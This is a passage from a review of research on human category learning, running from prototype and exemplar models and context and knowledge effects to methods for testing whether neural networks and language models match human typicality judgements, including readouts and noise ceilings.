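Researchers have since used the 5-4 design in more than 30 experiments, and exemplar models have usually fitted the results better. In 2000, the psychologists J. David Smith and John Paul Minda objected that the design's categories look nothing like natural ones. According to Zubek and Kuncheva, they pointed out that the categories have very few members, that some of these are ambiguous, and that people find the categories hard to learn. In one experiment, only 36 of 96 people managed an error-free run through the nine items in 32 attempts.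 Medin and Schaffer's own participants also struggled, with 19 of 32 reaching that standard for shapes. People who can't find any order in a category may resort to memorising its members, which would favour the exemplar model for reasons that don't apply to natural categories such as birds.

### Typicality without a prototype

The exemplar model also explains the results that seemed to show that people store an average. Nobody in Medin and Schaffer's experiments saw 1111 during training, but it differs in only one feature from four of the five members of A. With a similarity of 0.3 per mismatch, the model puts it in A with a probability of 0.86, which is higher than for four of the five items that people had practised. In the test, people put 1111 in A 94% of the time with shapes and 98% with faces. In the experiment with shapes, all 32 of them also thought they had seen it before. (This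 is less striking than it sounds, because they said the same of 87% of the new items.)

Medin and Schaffer could also explain the pattern of forgetting without a separate, longer-lasting memory of an average. In their model, people forget by losing the details that distinguish one memory from another, so all similarities rise. This lowers accuracy on a practised item because its advantage came from an exact match with its own memory trace. In a worked example, raising the similarity per mismatch from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced accuracy from roughly 90% to 65% for a practised item and from roughly 90% to 70% for a new one.

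The same holds for typicality ratings. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky (1988) explored the idea that people judge an item's typicality by its summed similarity to the members of the category. In the earlier toy category of a robin, a sparrow and a penguin, the robin matches itself and the sparrow exactly and differs from the penguin in three features (flying, singing and swimming), so its sum is 1 + 1 + 0.027, or 2.03. The penguin's sum is 1 + 0.027 + 0.027, or 1.05. The robin is therefore more typical than the penguin, although the model has no description of birds in general.

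Even Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance score does not favor either theory. Adding up each bird's weighted attributes, which look like a summary of the category, gave the robin 7 points and the penguin 4. Counting the attributes that a bird shares with each member of the category, including itself, gives the same totals. The robin shares three with itself, three with the sparrow and one with the penguin, which makes 7. The penguin shares two with itself and one with each of the others, which makes 4. The two methods always agree because they add up the same matches in a different order.

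A typicality gradient therefore does not show that someone has a prototype in mind, as Rosch warned in 1978. The same caution applies to neural networks. Telling the theories apart requires cases such as 1110 and 1010, in which closeness to the average and closeness to individual members conflict.

### From prototypes to exemplars during learning

Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, suspected that earlier experiments had favoured exemplar models over prototype models in two ways. The categories were small and hard to tell apart, and researchers usually compared the models only at the end of training, when people had seen the same few items dozens of times. Smith and Minda instead used larger categories and compared the models at every stage.

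The items were six-letter nonsense words. Each of the two categories had a prototype, such as *gafuzi* and *wysero*, and the other members combined letters from both prototypes. In the most informative condition, a category contained its prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and one exception that shared five of its six letters with the other category's prototype. Sixteen students classified each of the 14 words 40 times, and a sound after each answer indicated whether it was correct.

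Smith and Minda divided the 560 trials into ten stages and fitted both models to each student separately, because averaging over students had put the prototype model at a disadvantage in earlier work. They measured misfit by the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual proportions, so lower is better. Over the first three stages, the misfit was 0.47 for the prototype model and 0.56 for the exemplar model. Over the last three, it was 0.65 for the prototype model and 0.30 for the exemplar model.

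Each early proportion came from only four answers, so neither model could fit closely, and the gap between them could be small even if students used only prototypes. Smith and Minda checked this by simulating 500 such learners. The prototype model's advantage on the simulated data was 0.07, about the same as its early advantage with real students.

For more than 200 trials, students put the exceptions in the wrong category about as consistently as they put the ordinary words in the right one, even though the buzzer signaled each mistake. They behaved as if the exceptions had to follow the general pattern. Later they learned the exceptions too, which comparison with the prototype alone cannot explain.

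This sequence did not appear with every kind of category. For large categories without exceptions, the prototype model reliably fit better early on in one experiment but not in another. When each category had only four words, each four letters long, the prototype model never fit better, and by the end its misfit was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the exemplar model. Drawings of imaginary bugs gave similar results to the words, except that the exemplar model's late advantage for the larger categories fell just short of statistical significance. Smith and Minda concluded that people tend to start with prototypes when a category is large and coherent, and rely more on memorised items as these become familiar.

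Exemplar theorists replied that a single system could produce the whole sequence. Nosofsky and Johansen argued that similarity changes as people shift their attention between features and become more sensitive to differences. A beginner who confuses similar words will treat an exception like its neighbours, most of which belong to the other category. With practice, the learner increasingly matches the exception only to itself.

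A second reply, by Nosofsky and Safa Zaki in 2002, concerned how people turn evidence into answers. Under the basic formula, someone whose memories favour A by 80 to 20 chooses A only 80% of the time, but many people would choose it nearly always. Raising S_A and S_B to a power, γ, before dividing can account for this. The table shows the percentage of correct answers the exemplar model predicts for Smith and Minda's words, with equal attention to all six letters.

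| Similarity per mismatch | Prototype, γ = 1 | Exception, γ = 1 | Prototype, γ = 3 | Exception, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (early) | 84 | 42 | 99 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 89 | 58 | over 99 | 72 |
| 0.1 (late) | 94 | 87 | over 99 | over 99 |

With γ at 1, the version Smith and Minda tested, the model at first misclassifies the exceptions and later classifies them correctly. However, it cannot match both the students' high early accuracy on the prototypes and their low early accuracy on the exceptions. When it matches their early errors on the exceptions, its predictions for the prototypes are 19% too low on average. With γ at 3, the problem largely disappears.

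These replies show that the early results do not rule out an exemplar model, but they do not show that beginners use exemplars. With γ free to vary, the model fits both prototype-like and exemplar-like behaviour, so a good fit is less informative. Smith and Minda's case for prototypes has a similar weakness. Their prototype model adds up matching letters, while their exemplar model multiplies mismatches, so the two differ in how they compute similarity as well as in what they store.

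Prototype and exemplar models may also be less distinct than the debate suggests. Zubek and Kuncheva point out that, mathematically, they differ only in how many points represent a category. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) describes the same continuum in terms of probability. A prototype model assumes that the members of a category spread out from one centre in a fixed shape, such as a bell curve, while an exemplar model in effect puts a small bump around every known member and adds the bumps up. Models between the two have a few centres per category, for example one for songbirds and one for seabirds.

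In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) used a program called Cobweb, which combines both extremes. It sorts examples into a tree, with individual examples at the tips and increasingly general summaries on the branches above them. Cobweb does better on 1010 than on 1110, as people do, and it misclassifies Smith and Minda's exceptions at first but learns them later. The timing depends on one parameter, which controls how much evidence the program needs before it relies on a small group of examples. At low settings, it classifies the exceptions correctly from the first stage. MacLellan and colleagues chose a setting that produced the human pattern, so the result shows that one system can make the transition, but it doesn't explain why people make it when they do.

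### Tests on fruit, furniture and rocks

Applying these models to real categories is difficult because nobody knows which features people use. An experimenter can list the four features of a coloured shape but not those of an apple. Researchers usually build a map, often with more than two dimensions, from people's similarity ratings and use an item's position on it instead of a list of features.

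This takes a lot of ratings. Izydorczyk and Bröder (2026) published such maps in *Food, mammals, & countries*, with 80 items in each of those three domains. Eighty items make 3,160 pairs, so each participant rated a random 5% of them, and about 25 to 33 people rated each pair. Taking the positions from a neural network instead takes less work.

Gert Storms and colleagues in Belgium used similarity ratings to compare the prototype and exemplar models on categories that people already know. In one study, they predicted whether people would call familiar and unfamiliar foods fruits or vegetables. In another, published in 2008, Wouter Voorspoels, Wolf Vanpaemel and Storms predicted typicality ratings for broad categories of the kind that Rosch had studied. Although typicality ratings had made prototypes popular, the exemplar model predicted these ratings better than the prototype model did, both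 for averages over many people and for individuals.

In these studies, though, the stored "exemplars" of fruit are kinds of fruit, such as apple, pear and lemon, rather than particular apples that someone once ate. Each kind is itself a category, which a person could well represent by a prototype. The results therefore suggest that people think of fruit in terms of several kinds of fruit, but do not show whether people remember individual objects.

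Nosofsky and his colleagues collected similarity ratings for large sets of rock photographs and taught people to sort the photographs into the types that geologists use. Most people know little about rocks, so the experimenter controls what the learner has seen, but the categories and their variety come from nature. In 2022, Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar compared exemplar and prototype models on such categories. They included conditions that should favour a prototype model, such as large categories and a delay before the test, and the exemplar model still fit the results better. This weakens the objection that exemplar models succeed only with tiny artificial categories. But the rock experiments took place in a laboratory, where people studied labelled pictures one after another.

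### Whether exemplars are a theory of concepts

Murphy has criticised exemplar models on broader grounds. According to Metapsychology's review of his book *The Big Book of Concepts*, he argued that ordinary categories have many members and a rich structure, and are easier to learn than those in the typical experiment, so it is unclear what the experiments imply about ordinary categories. He also thought exemplar models have trouble explaining findings from other kinds of research. One is that people prefer to name things at a middle level, calling an object a chair rather than furniture or a kitchen chair. Another is induction, in which people who learn that robins have some property infer that other birds have it too.

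In *Is there an exemplar theory of concepts?* (2016), Murphy argued that there is no full exemplar theory of concepts. Exemplar models predict which of two categories someone will choose, and Murphy accepted that remembered examples play a part in such choices. But people do much more with concepts than make such choices. They know that all robins are birds and that all birds are animals, they understand general statements about birds, and they learn facts from books about species they have never seen. It is unclear what an exemplar model would store in these cases. Someone who sees a robin might store it as a robin, a bird, an animal or all three, and the models' formulas do not specify which.

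One answer is that exemplar models were never meant to cover all this, since Medin and Schaffer's proposal was only about classification judgements. Giving this answer means accepting Murphy's main point, but it does not affect the models' predictions about classification.

A more ambitious answer extends the exemplar approach to meaning in general. Jones (2018) describes a small but growing group of models that learn word meanings by storing the individual contexts in which words occur. These models store no summary of a word's meaning. They construct one only when it is needed, by retrieving many stored contexts at once. General knowledge about birds could arise in this way from memories of particular sentences and occasions. So far, these models deal mainly with word meanings and do not explain all the findings Murphy had in mind.

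Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, agreed with Murphy that one can accept exemplar effects without accepting exemplar models. A summary can record which features go together as well as how common each one is. If a person's summary of birds records that birds that swim under water and stand upright tend not to fly, a penguin will fit it fairly well even if the person remembers no particular penguin. Barsalou noted that a neural network can store such combinations in its hidden units, those between its input and its output. A network could therefore do better on 1010 than on 1110, or learn an exception such as the penguin, without keeping a separate record of any training example.

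## Experiments on context, goals and background knowledge

Rosch's raters saw a category's name and a list of its members, without a situation in which they might encounter those members. Adding a situation can change both which items people include in the category and how they rank its members by typicality.

In the early 1970s, the linguist William Labov tested the boundary between cups and bowls by asking people to name line drawings of vessels. They called vessels about as wide as they were deep "cups" and the widest ones "bowls", and disagreed about those in between. Labov then asked people to imagine the same vessels filled with coffee, mashed potatoes or cut flowers. With mashed potatoes, they switched from "cup" to "bowl" at a narrower width than before. Improbable Research's *Is it a Mug or Cup?* (2017) reports that Labov used the answers to work out a mathematical definition of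 "cup". It gives a range of shapes that people consistently call cups, and the range grows with each further cup-like feature, such as a handle or use for hot drinks. Outside the range, the chance that someone says "cup" falls gradually.

### Sentences that change the order

Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben (1983) tested whether context changes how typical a category's members are. *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* (Medin and Shoben, 1988) describes their experiments. People first read either a neutral sentence (Mary watched a bird all day) or one that gave a context (she saw a bird swimming, or she looked at a bird on a telephone wire). The experimenters then timed people as they read that Mary was very fond of ducks. People read this fastest after the swimming bird and slowest after the bird on the wire. Members that people judge typical without any context had a reading-time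 advantage only after the neutral sentence.

Roth and Shoben found that the order of typicality ratings also depended on the sentence. Cows and goats were more typical animals than horses and mules when the sentence was about milking, and less typical when it was about riding.

Roth and Shoben found evidence against a simple explanation of these results, in which the sentence only brings a particular member to mind, such as a duck, and people judge the others by their similarity to it. They used two sentences for which coffee was the best example of a beverage. In one, a secretary had the beverage during her morning break, and in the other a truck driver had it with a doughnut. If people had judged the other drinks by their similarity to coffee, the order of tea and milk should have been the same both times. But tea was a better example than milk for the secretary, and milk was a better example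 than tea for the truck driver. A separate experiment that measured reading times gave the same result.

Another objection is that people who read about a swimming bird are judging birds that swim rather than birds in general. This is plausible for the duck, since few other birds fit the sentence, but less so for the drinks, because a secretary or a truck driver could easily have either.

Roth (1980), in *Context Effects on the Representation of Meaning*, also timed people as they decided whether the category word in a sentence could refer to a given item. They said yes faster when other people had judged that the item fit the word in that sentence. The item's typicality without context did not affect their speed.

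### Goals, ideals and other people's viewpoints

Some categories hardly exist outside a particular situation. Children, pets and family heirlooms, for example, have little in common except as things to save from a burning house. Barsalou called these ad hoc categories, and his article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises the research on them. He found that their typicality gradients are as strong as those of ordinary categories, even though their members resemble one another much less than birds do.

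However, these gradients depend on how close an item comes to an ideal, a feature that a member should have to serve the goal as well as possible. Family resemblance does not predict them. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories, which is neither the average nor the most common value, since few such foods have none. A prototype that averaged the calories of diet foods would make a food with a middling number the best example, but people judge foods with hardly any to be better examples. Items also become more typical the more often people use them for the goal.

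Barsalou thinks that people build ad hoc categories while planning, rather than learning them from examples. Someone in Glasgow planning a holiday might look for places they can reach by train with as few changes as possible, and come up with Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris. If people pursue a goal regularly, they remember the category, and it may get its own word. Barsalou's examples include "food" and "payment".

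Ideals also affect ordinary categories. Vegetables are more typical the more nutritious they are, and family resemblance has an additional effect. In 2000, Elizabeth Lynch, John Coley and Medin found that tree experts considered tall trees, rather than trees of average height, the best examples of trees.

If typicality depends on goals, it should also depend on whose goals a rater has in mind. In 1984, Barsalou and Daniel Sewell asked American students to rate items from viewpoints such as those of a French person, a Chinese person, a business person or a hippie. Students who took the same viewpoint agreed with one another, but ratings from different viewpoints showed little agreement. *Semantic Memory*, an encyclopedia article, reports that North Americans changed their ratings of birds when they took a South American's viewpoint. The raters in these studies may have been wrong about what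 French people or South Americans think, but they could produce more than one typicality gradient for the same category. Ratings also differ between real groups. In southern Florida, the birds people find typical depend partly on whether they are Hispanic.

A person's typicality ratings drift over time even when nobody asks them to take a new viewpoint. Hampton's *How do people use and appraise concepts?* describes a study by Barsalou and his colleagues in which students' ratings correlated with their own earlier ratings at 0.92 after an hour but at 0.76 after a month.

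Other experiments found much less flexibility. Dieciuc and Folstein (2018), in *Typicality*, describe one by Kim and Murphy in which taking another perspective changed people's judgements of what was ideal but not of what was typical. In another, Hampton, Danièle Dubois and Wenchi Yeh told people to classify items for different practical and technical purposes. The purpose mostly made no difference, and ratings given without a context still predicted people's decisions just as well. The only condition that changed the decisions also implied a particular situation.

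Brain disease provides a different kind of evidence for stability. People with semantic dementia gradually lose their knowledge of what words mean and what things are, starting with atypical members of categories. A patient may no longer count a penguin as a bird but may count a butterfly as one. Some patients draw camels without humps and ducks with four legs.

Dieciuc and Folstein suggest that both sides are right. In their view, long-term memory stores features that regularly occur together in a person's experience, and this produces a stable gradient. A task or goal then determines which stored knowledge the person uses, and this can produce a different gradient. The proposal fits the evidence but predicts little until someone specifies when people rely on each gradient, and Dieciuc and Folstein only speculate about that. The experiments suggest that a concrete situation changes judgements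 more reliably than an instruction to think like somebody else.

### Similarity and explanation

Murphy and Medin made a more basic objection to similarity in their 1985 paper. A plum and a lawnmower share any number of features, such as weighing less than a tonne, weighing less than two tonnes, and not having existed ten million years ago. Any two things can therefore be as similar as one likes, depending on which features one counts. Saying that birds form a category because they are similar explains nothing until one specifies which features count and how much. The explanation is circular if researchers choose the features because they already know which animals are birds.

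Rosch argued that features occur in clusters, such as feathers, wings and beaks. Murphy and Medin replied that people can't notice all the possible correlations between features, because there are far too many, and that they notice mainly those they can explain. For example, wings make flight possible, and flight lets a bird nest in a tree. In Murphy and Medin's view, a category is coherent because people have a theory of why its members are as they are. They meant everyday causal knowledge, which may be sketchy or wrong, not a scientific theory.

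Medin and Shoben's experiments support this argument. The researchers showed 46 students sets of three descriptions, such as white, grey and black hair, and asked which two were most similar. Each student judged the three colours with only one noun.

| Noun | White and grey most similar | Grey and black most similar |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | 73% | 27% |
| Clouds | 43% | 57% |
| Bears | 23% | 77% |

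Medin and Shoben's explanation is that hair turns grey and then white with age, while grey and black clouds both mean a storm. Only about 15 students judged each noun, so the small majority for clouds would be weak evidence on its own. But in 13 of the 16 sets of adjectives, the preference changed by at least 20 percentage points between nouns, far more than expected by chance.

Another of Medin and Shoben's experiments showed that a feature can be equally common in two categories but matter more in one of them. Students thought that practically all bananas and all boomerangs are curved. But when rated from 0 to 10 on how well it belonged in its category, a straight banana got 3.79 and a straight boomerang only 1.14. A square cantaloupe got 2.36 and a square basketball 0.21. Shape has little to do with being a cantaloupe, but a basketball has to be round to be dribbled. Medin and Shoben had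 predicted which member of each pair would get the lower rating, and in 14 of 15 pairs most students' ratings agreed with them.

People's explanations also seem to depend on more than correlations between features. Hampton's *Concepts in human adults* describes research by Daniel Heussen, who asked students how satisfying they found explanations such as "axes are dangerous because they are sharp". Students found these more satisfying when other students judged that one feature (being dangerous) depended on the other (being sharp). How often the two features occur together in other objects made no difference.

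These studies used familiar things, about which people had learned both facts and causes over many years. Murphy and his colleagues used invented categories to separate the two. In 1997, Emilie Lin and Murphy showed two groups the same drawings of an unfamiliar tool with a loop at one end. One group read that hunters used it to catch animals by putting the loop around their necks, while the other read that it sprayed fertiliser and that the loop was only for hanging it up. Later, people in the first group tended to reject a tool without a loop, while people in the second group tended to accept it. The groups still differed when they saw each drawing for only a fraction of a second.

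This is hard to explain by similarity to stored examples alone. Both groups had seen the same drawings, so an average of them, or a memory of each one, would be the same for both groups. The description must have changed how much weight people gave the loop.

Knowledge also speeds up learning. In 1994, Murphy and Paul Allopenna taught people categories of vehicles. People learned much faster when a category's features made sense together, such as treads and heavy insulation on a vehicle for the Arctic. In 2000, Kaplan and Murphy found that people benefited even if each item had only one feature related to the category's theme. One explanation is that the theme gives people a rule of thumb for sorting the items before they have learned the other features.

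But knowledge does not always override appearance. In a study by Lance Rips, people read about a bird that came to look like an insect after exposure to toxic waste. They judged it more typical of insects but still more likely to be a bird. Hampton and his colleagues repeated the study. Among students who also rated typicality, 17 judged that such creatures had stayed the same kind of animal and 12 that they had changed. Among students who did not, 8 judged that the creatures had stayed the same kind and 19 that they had changed. Hampton suggests these students thought that such a large outward change must have altered the animal's insides, so they may still have been reasoning about causes.

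A network may also be able to learn some of this without theories. In 2004, Timothy Rogers and James McClelland trained one on statements such as that a robin can sing. It learned which features go with many others, and Hampton points out that this gives a measure of how central a feature is. Making a washing machine yellow need not change anything else about it, but removing the drum would. This partly answers Murphy and Medin, because some of what looks like causal knowledge can come from correlations. Lin and Murphy's result is harder to explain this way, since the groups' experience of the tool differed only in the description they were given. A network could reproduce that result only if it had already learned about traps and sprayers and could apply this knowledge to the new object.

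### Pet fish

Prototype theories have another problem with phrases. People understand "pet fish" without having learned it as a separate category, so they must work out its meaning from "pet" and "fish". In 1981, Osherson and Smith asked how a prototype theory could explain this. The obvious tool was fuzzy set theory, the mathematics of graded membership. Under its standard rule, a thing's degree of membership in "A and B" is the lower of its degrees of membership in A and in B.

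This rule gives the wrong answer for a guppy. If a guppy scored 0.3 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish, it would score 0.3 as a pet fish, but people consider it an excellent one. Any other rule that keeps a combination from scoring higher than its parts would also fail. The standard rule also makes some contradictions partly true. If Harold is bald to degree 0.5, he is also not bald to degree 0.5, so "Harold is bald and not bald" comes out half true when it should be false.

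Smith and Osherson later proposed a model of how prototypes combine. Each feature of a concept has a weight, and "votes" show how common its possible values are. In Medin and Shoben's example, the colour of apples has 25 votes for red, 5 for green and none for brown, and a weight of 1. Adding the word "red" moves all 30 votes to red and doubles the weight. To score an object on a feature, the model subtracts the unmatched votes of both the object and the concept from the matching votes, then multiplies the result by the weight. A red apple has 30 red votes, of which 25 match the concept of an apple. That leaves 5 unmatched votes for the object and 5 for the concept, so its colour score is (25 − 5 − 5) × 1 = 15. The table gives the other scores for colour only, because shape and texture add the same amount each time.

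| Object | As an apple | As a red apple | As a brown apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 15 | 60 | −120 |
| Brown apple | −60 | −120 | 60 |

In the model, a brown apple is a poor example of an apple but a good example of a brown apple. This matches people's ratings and contradicts the rule from fuzzy set theory. The model could treat the guppy similarly.

However, the model changes only the feature that the adjective names. Medin and Shoben therefore tested adjectives that carry information about other features. Students rated small metal spoons (7.44 on average) and large wooden spoons (7.14) as more typical than large metal spoons (4.68) and small wooden ones (2.44). If "large" changed only the size of a spoon, the material that is more typical for small spoons should also be more typical for large ones. This prediction failed for 19 of the 20 nouns they tested. People know that wooden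 spoons are for stirring and metal ones also for eating, so the word "wooden" makes them think of a larger spoon.

Hampton's research raises the same kind of problem for membership. In his studies, 54% of people agreed that an elevator is a vehicle, but 80% of another sample agreed that it is a machine that is a vehicle. If the samples were alike, many people would accept the combination and reject one of its parts. For a desk lamp, 80% agreed that it is furniture, and 74% agreed that it is a household appliance that is not furniture. On the same assumption, at least 54% would accept both statements, although they contradict each other. *Quantum Interference and Superposition in Cognition* (Aerts, 2007) gives Hampton's figures for chess, which people rated 0.35 as a sport, 0.94 as a game and 0.79 as both.

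The word "or" leads to similar inconsistencies. Only 10% of Hampton's subjects called a mushroom a vegetable and none called it a fruit, but 50% agreed that it is one or the other. An item can also score lower in the combined category than in either category alone. Aerts reports an experiment with 40 students in which ashtrays scored 0.7 as house furnishings and 0.3 as furniture, but only 0.25 as "house furnishings or furniture".

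Hampton proposes that people combine the features of the two concepts and compare the item with the result, rather than thinking about overlapping sets. The concept of a pet fish keeps the features of fish that a pet can have and the features of pets that a fish can have, and a guppy matches all of these. Thinking of vehicles as machines gives more weight to having a source of power and less to travelling along a road, so an elevator fits better. For mushrooms, people may use the features that fruits and vegetables share, such as being edible and sold as fresh produce. This explains many of the odd results, but it does not obviously explain why an ashtray fits less well when there are two categories to choose from.

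### Letting the weights change

The most common defence of similarity is that context changes the weights of the features, as the attention weights in the generalized context model allow. This explains some of Medin and Shoben's results well. Students most often chose gold and silver as the most similar pair for coins, and brass and gold for railings. Suppose that gold and brass differ by 1 in colour and 8 in value, and gold and silver by 6 in colour and 2 in value. If colour has 90% of the weight, the distances are 1.7 for gold and brass and 5.6 for gold and silver. If value has 90%, they are 7.3 and 2.4, so gold is now closer to silver.

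The same method fails for hair and clouds if darkness is the only feature. A larger weight stretches the distances from white to grey and from grey to black by the same factor, so it can't change which is shorter. One could add features, such as being a sign of age or of a storm. But then the added features, not the weights, would explain the result, and a theory that allows any feature to be added could fit any result.

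*A Comparison of Context Effects for Typicality and Category Membership Ratings* (Caplan and Barr, 1988) discusses another reply from exemplar theorists, who propose that context changes which remembered members people use for comparison. This would explain the spoon results, because most of the wooden spoons that people remember are large. Medin and Shoben also thought it might be a mistake to assume that people summarise their examples early on. Memories are less help in explaining how people judge a square basketball, which nobody has seen, or how people who have never had a fire judge what to save from one.

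In both replies, people still judge by similarity, but similarity alone does not explain categories. Something has to set the weights or select the memories, and in many of these experiments it is people's knowledge of hair, storms or spoons. Medin and Shoben concluded that whatever determines the weights would have to do "the lion's share of the explanatory work".

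## What it means for a model to match a graded category

The psychological evidence goes well beyond typicality ratings, so the claim that a network "matches" human categories can mean at least six things.

| What the model would share with people | What researchers have to compare |
|---|---|
| The ranking of a category's members | Typicality scores and ratings, within each category |
| The boundary | Yes-or-no decisions, and how far people disagree about them |
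| The consequences of typicality | Confidence, and how readily a new fact about one member spreads to others |
| The errors during learning | Mistakes at each stage of training |
| The effects of context | Changes in the ranking from one situation to another |
| The process | Internal workings, or cases in which rival processes give different answers |

Most published results compare rankings. Even a perfect rank correlation is rather weak evidence of a match, because it ignores the size of the differences between ratings. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), which compared word ratings from people and language models, people gave "bicycle" 6.81 for concreteness and "bid" 3.42. GPT-4o gave them 7 and 2.96, and a small model gave them 4.73 and 4.50. All three put the words in the same order, but the small model rated them almost the same.

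A model can also rank items correctly but put the category boundary in the wrong place. In the earlier illustration of Hampton's threshold model, bookends had a similarity to furniture of 5 and were a borderline case. A model with the same similarities that accepted everything above 4 would rank the items as people do, but it would classify bookends as clearly furniture.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) offers one way to test whether a model has the right amount of doubt. It rescales the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" to add up to 1, then compares them with the proportion of people who gave each answer. This does not test who disagrees with whom, so a model could match the overall percentages for darts and hiking and still miss the pattern that Verheyen and Storms found, in which people who accept one as a sport are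 less likely to accept the other.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested the boundaries between image categories such as lion and golden retriever. They used four existing classifiers trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to an image. They made 1,008 pictures with an image generator, each designed so that two of the classifiers would confidently choose different labels. Sixty people chose between the same two labels. The classifiers agreed with individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

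The four classifiers' average agreement with people had to be 50%, because two of them disagreed about every picture and exactly one of those two agreed with any given person. A fairer figure comes from 17 similar classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for pairs of participants. The gap is still clear, but the pictures were chosen to be difficult for such classifiers.

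Typicality also affects other judgements. For example, people more readily extend a new fact to all birds if they learn it about robins rather than penguins. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) tested language models for this effect in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* They varied the item in a sentence and measured the probability of a following sentence about the whole category.

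Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, found that some language models match people's typicality rankings but not their confidence. They tested nine models from around 2018 and 2019, making 50 variants of each by randomly switching off some of its units. In all nine, the category name tended to be more probable with more typical members. In models like Google's BERT, which fill in missing words, the variants also disagreed more about atypical members, much as people are less certain about them. In models like OpenAI's GPT-2, which predict the next word, the variants disagreed more about typical members. Roberts and colleagues speculate that this is because people rarely bother to write "A sparrow is a bird". Disagreement among variants is only a rough substitute for confidence, but the two types of model clearly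 differ on it.

A finished model's behaviour also doesn't show how it learned. The students in Smith and Minda's study misclassified the exceptions for a long time before they got them right. A program that stored every word with its label on the first trial would end up with the same answers without first making those errors.

Older networks such as word2vec give each word a single embedding, so the cosine between "cow" and "animal" is the same whether the sentence is about milking or riding. Such a network could reproduce Rosch's ratings perfectly but not Roth and Shoben's finding that typicality changes with context. A network whose rankings changed with every rewording would also fail to match people, because some instructions leave their judgements almost unchanged.

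Finally, a model may give the same answers as people but reach them by a different process. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that this difference need not matter when people and AI systems work together, as long as the results agree. It does matter to psychologists who want to use a network as a theory of the mind.

### One network, several gradients

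People give typicality ratings when asked, but to get a typicality score from a network, researchers have to choose a procedure, called a readout. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (Renner, Denis and colleagues, 2023) compared six readouts of the same BERT model. The table gives each readout's average Spearman correlation with two sets of human ratings, Rosch's and those that Morrow and Duffy collected from young British adults and published in 2005.

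| Readout | Rosch | Morrow and Duffy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "bird" in "A robin is a bird" (Misra and colleagues' method) | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Probability of "robin" in the same sentence | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "robin" in place of "bird" in sentences from Wikipedia | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of such sentences before and after the replacement | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Cosine between the words' average embeddings | 0.30 | 0.43 |
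| Highest cosine between clusters of embeddings, which separate a word's senses | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The network is the same in every row, yet the correlation with Rosch's ratings ranges from 0.24 to 0.40. A low correlation may therefore mean either that the network lacks a human-like gradient or that the readout does not capture it. High correlations may partly result from searching across layers, since the last three rows give the figure for whichever layer did best. A stricter test would choose the layer using some categories and report the correlation for others.

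Researchers can also ask newer models for a rating directly. But according to *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found in 2023 that models' answers to questions about language differ systematically from the probabilities the same models assign to words. The difference grew as the questions became less like next-word prediction.

It is not obvious whether to trust a model's answers or its probabilities. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model's answers about grammar are not based on its own probabilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) suggests that the two methods may test different abilities, roughly comprehension and production, and that researchers need both. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* combined the two methods by calculating each rating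 from the model's probabilities for the possible answers, because this generally agreed better with people's ratings.

People's concepts can also be measured in several ways, such as by asking them to rate items, list features or compare pairs. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether such measures agree. They estimated the similarities among 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools from lists of features, from choices of which of two items was more like a third, and from ratings of pairs. For people, similarities from one task accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in those from another, even though the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other data from Americans. For OpenAI's GPT-3, similarities from the pair ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in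 those from either of the other tasks.

Suresh and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 may have no stable conceptual core behind its answers. The result covers only 30 items and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and much of the agreement in people could come from the easy distinction between animals and tools. But it shows why a match on one task is weak evidence. Psychologists have to check whether a model would give similar results on another task, which they can usually assume with people.

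### Noise ceilings and the choice of norms

Whether a correlation of 0.5 is good depends partly on how consistent the human data are. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that any model could reach with them. To estimate it, researchers split the raters into two random halves and correlate the halves' average ratings. If that correlation is r, then

- reliability of the full average = 2r / (1 + r)
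- noise ceiling = √reliability

The first step corrects for each half having only half the raters. The square root is taken because reliability measures the agreement between two noisy averages. A perfect model would have no noise of its own, so it could agree with a noisy average more closely than another noisy average does.

For the birds in Uyeda and Mandler's norms, the two halves' rankings correlated at 0.78, which gives a reliability of 0.88 and a ceiling of about 0.94. A model with a correlation of 0.47 would be at half the ceiling, and noise would explain very little of the shortfall. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used people's ratings of how safe streets look. The halves of those ratings correlated at only 0.356, which gives a reliability of 0.525 and a ceiling a little over 0.7, so a correlation of 0.5 would be respectable.

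Researchers sometimes leave out the square root when they calculate the ceiling from the reliability. Suppose that the reliability is 0.64 and a model correlates with the ratings at 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by 0.64 gives 94%, but the ceiling is the square root of 0.64, or 0.8, so the model has reached only 75% of it. It explains 56% of the variance that it could explain (0.36 out of 0.64). Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) discuss this mistake for brain recordings in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*. They also found that the common methods underestimate the true ceiling in various situations, which makes models look better than they are.

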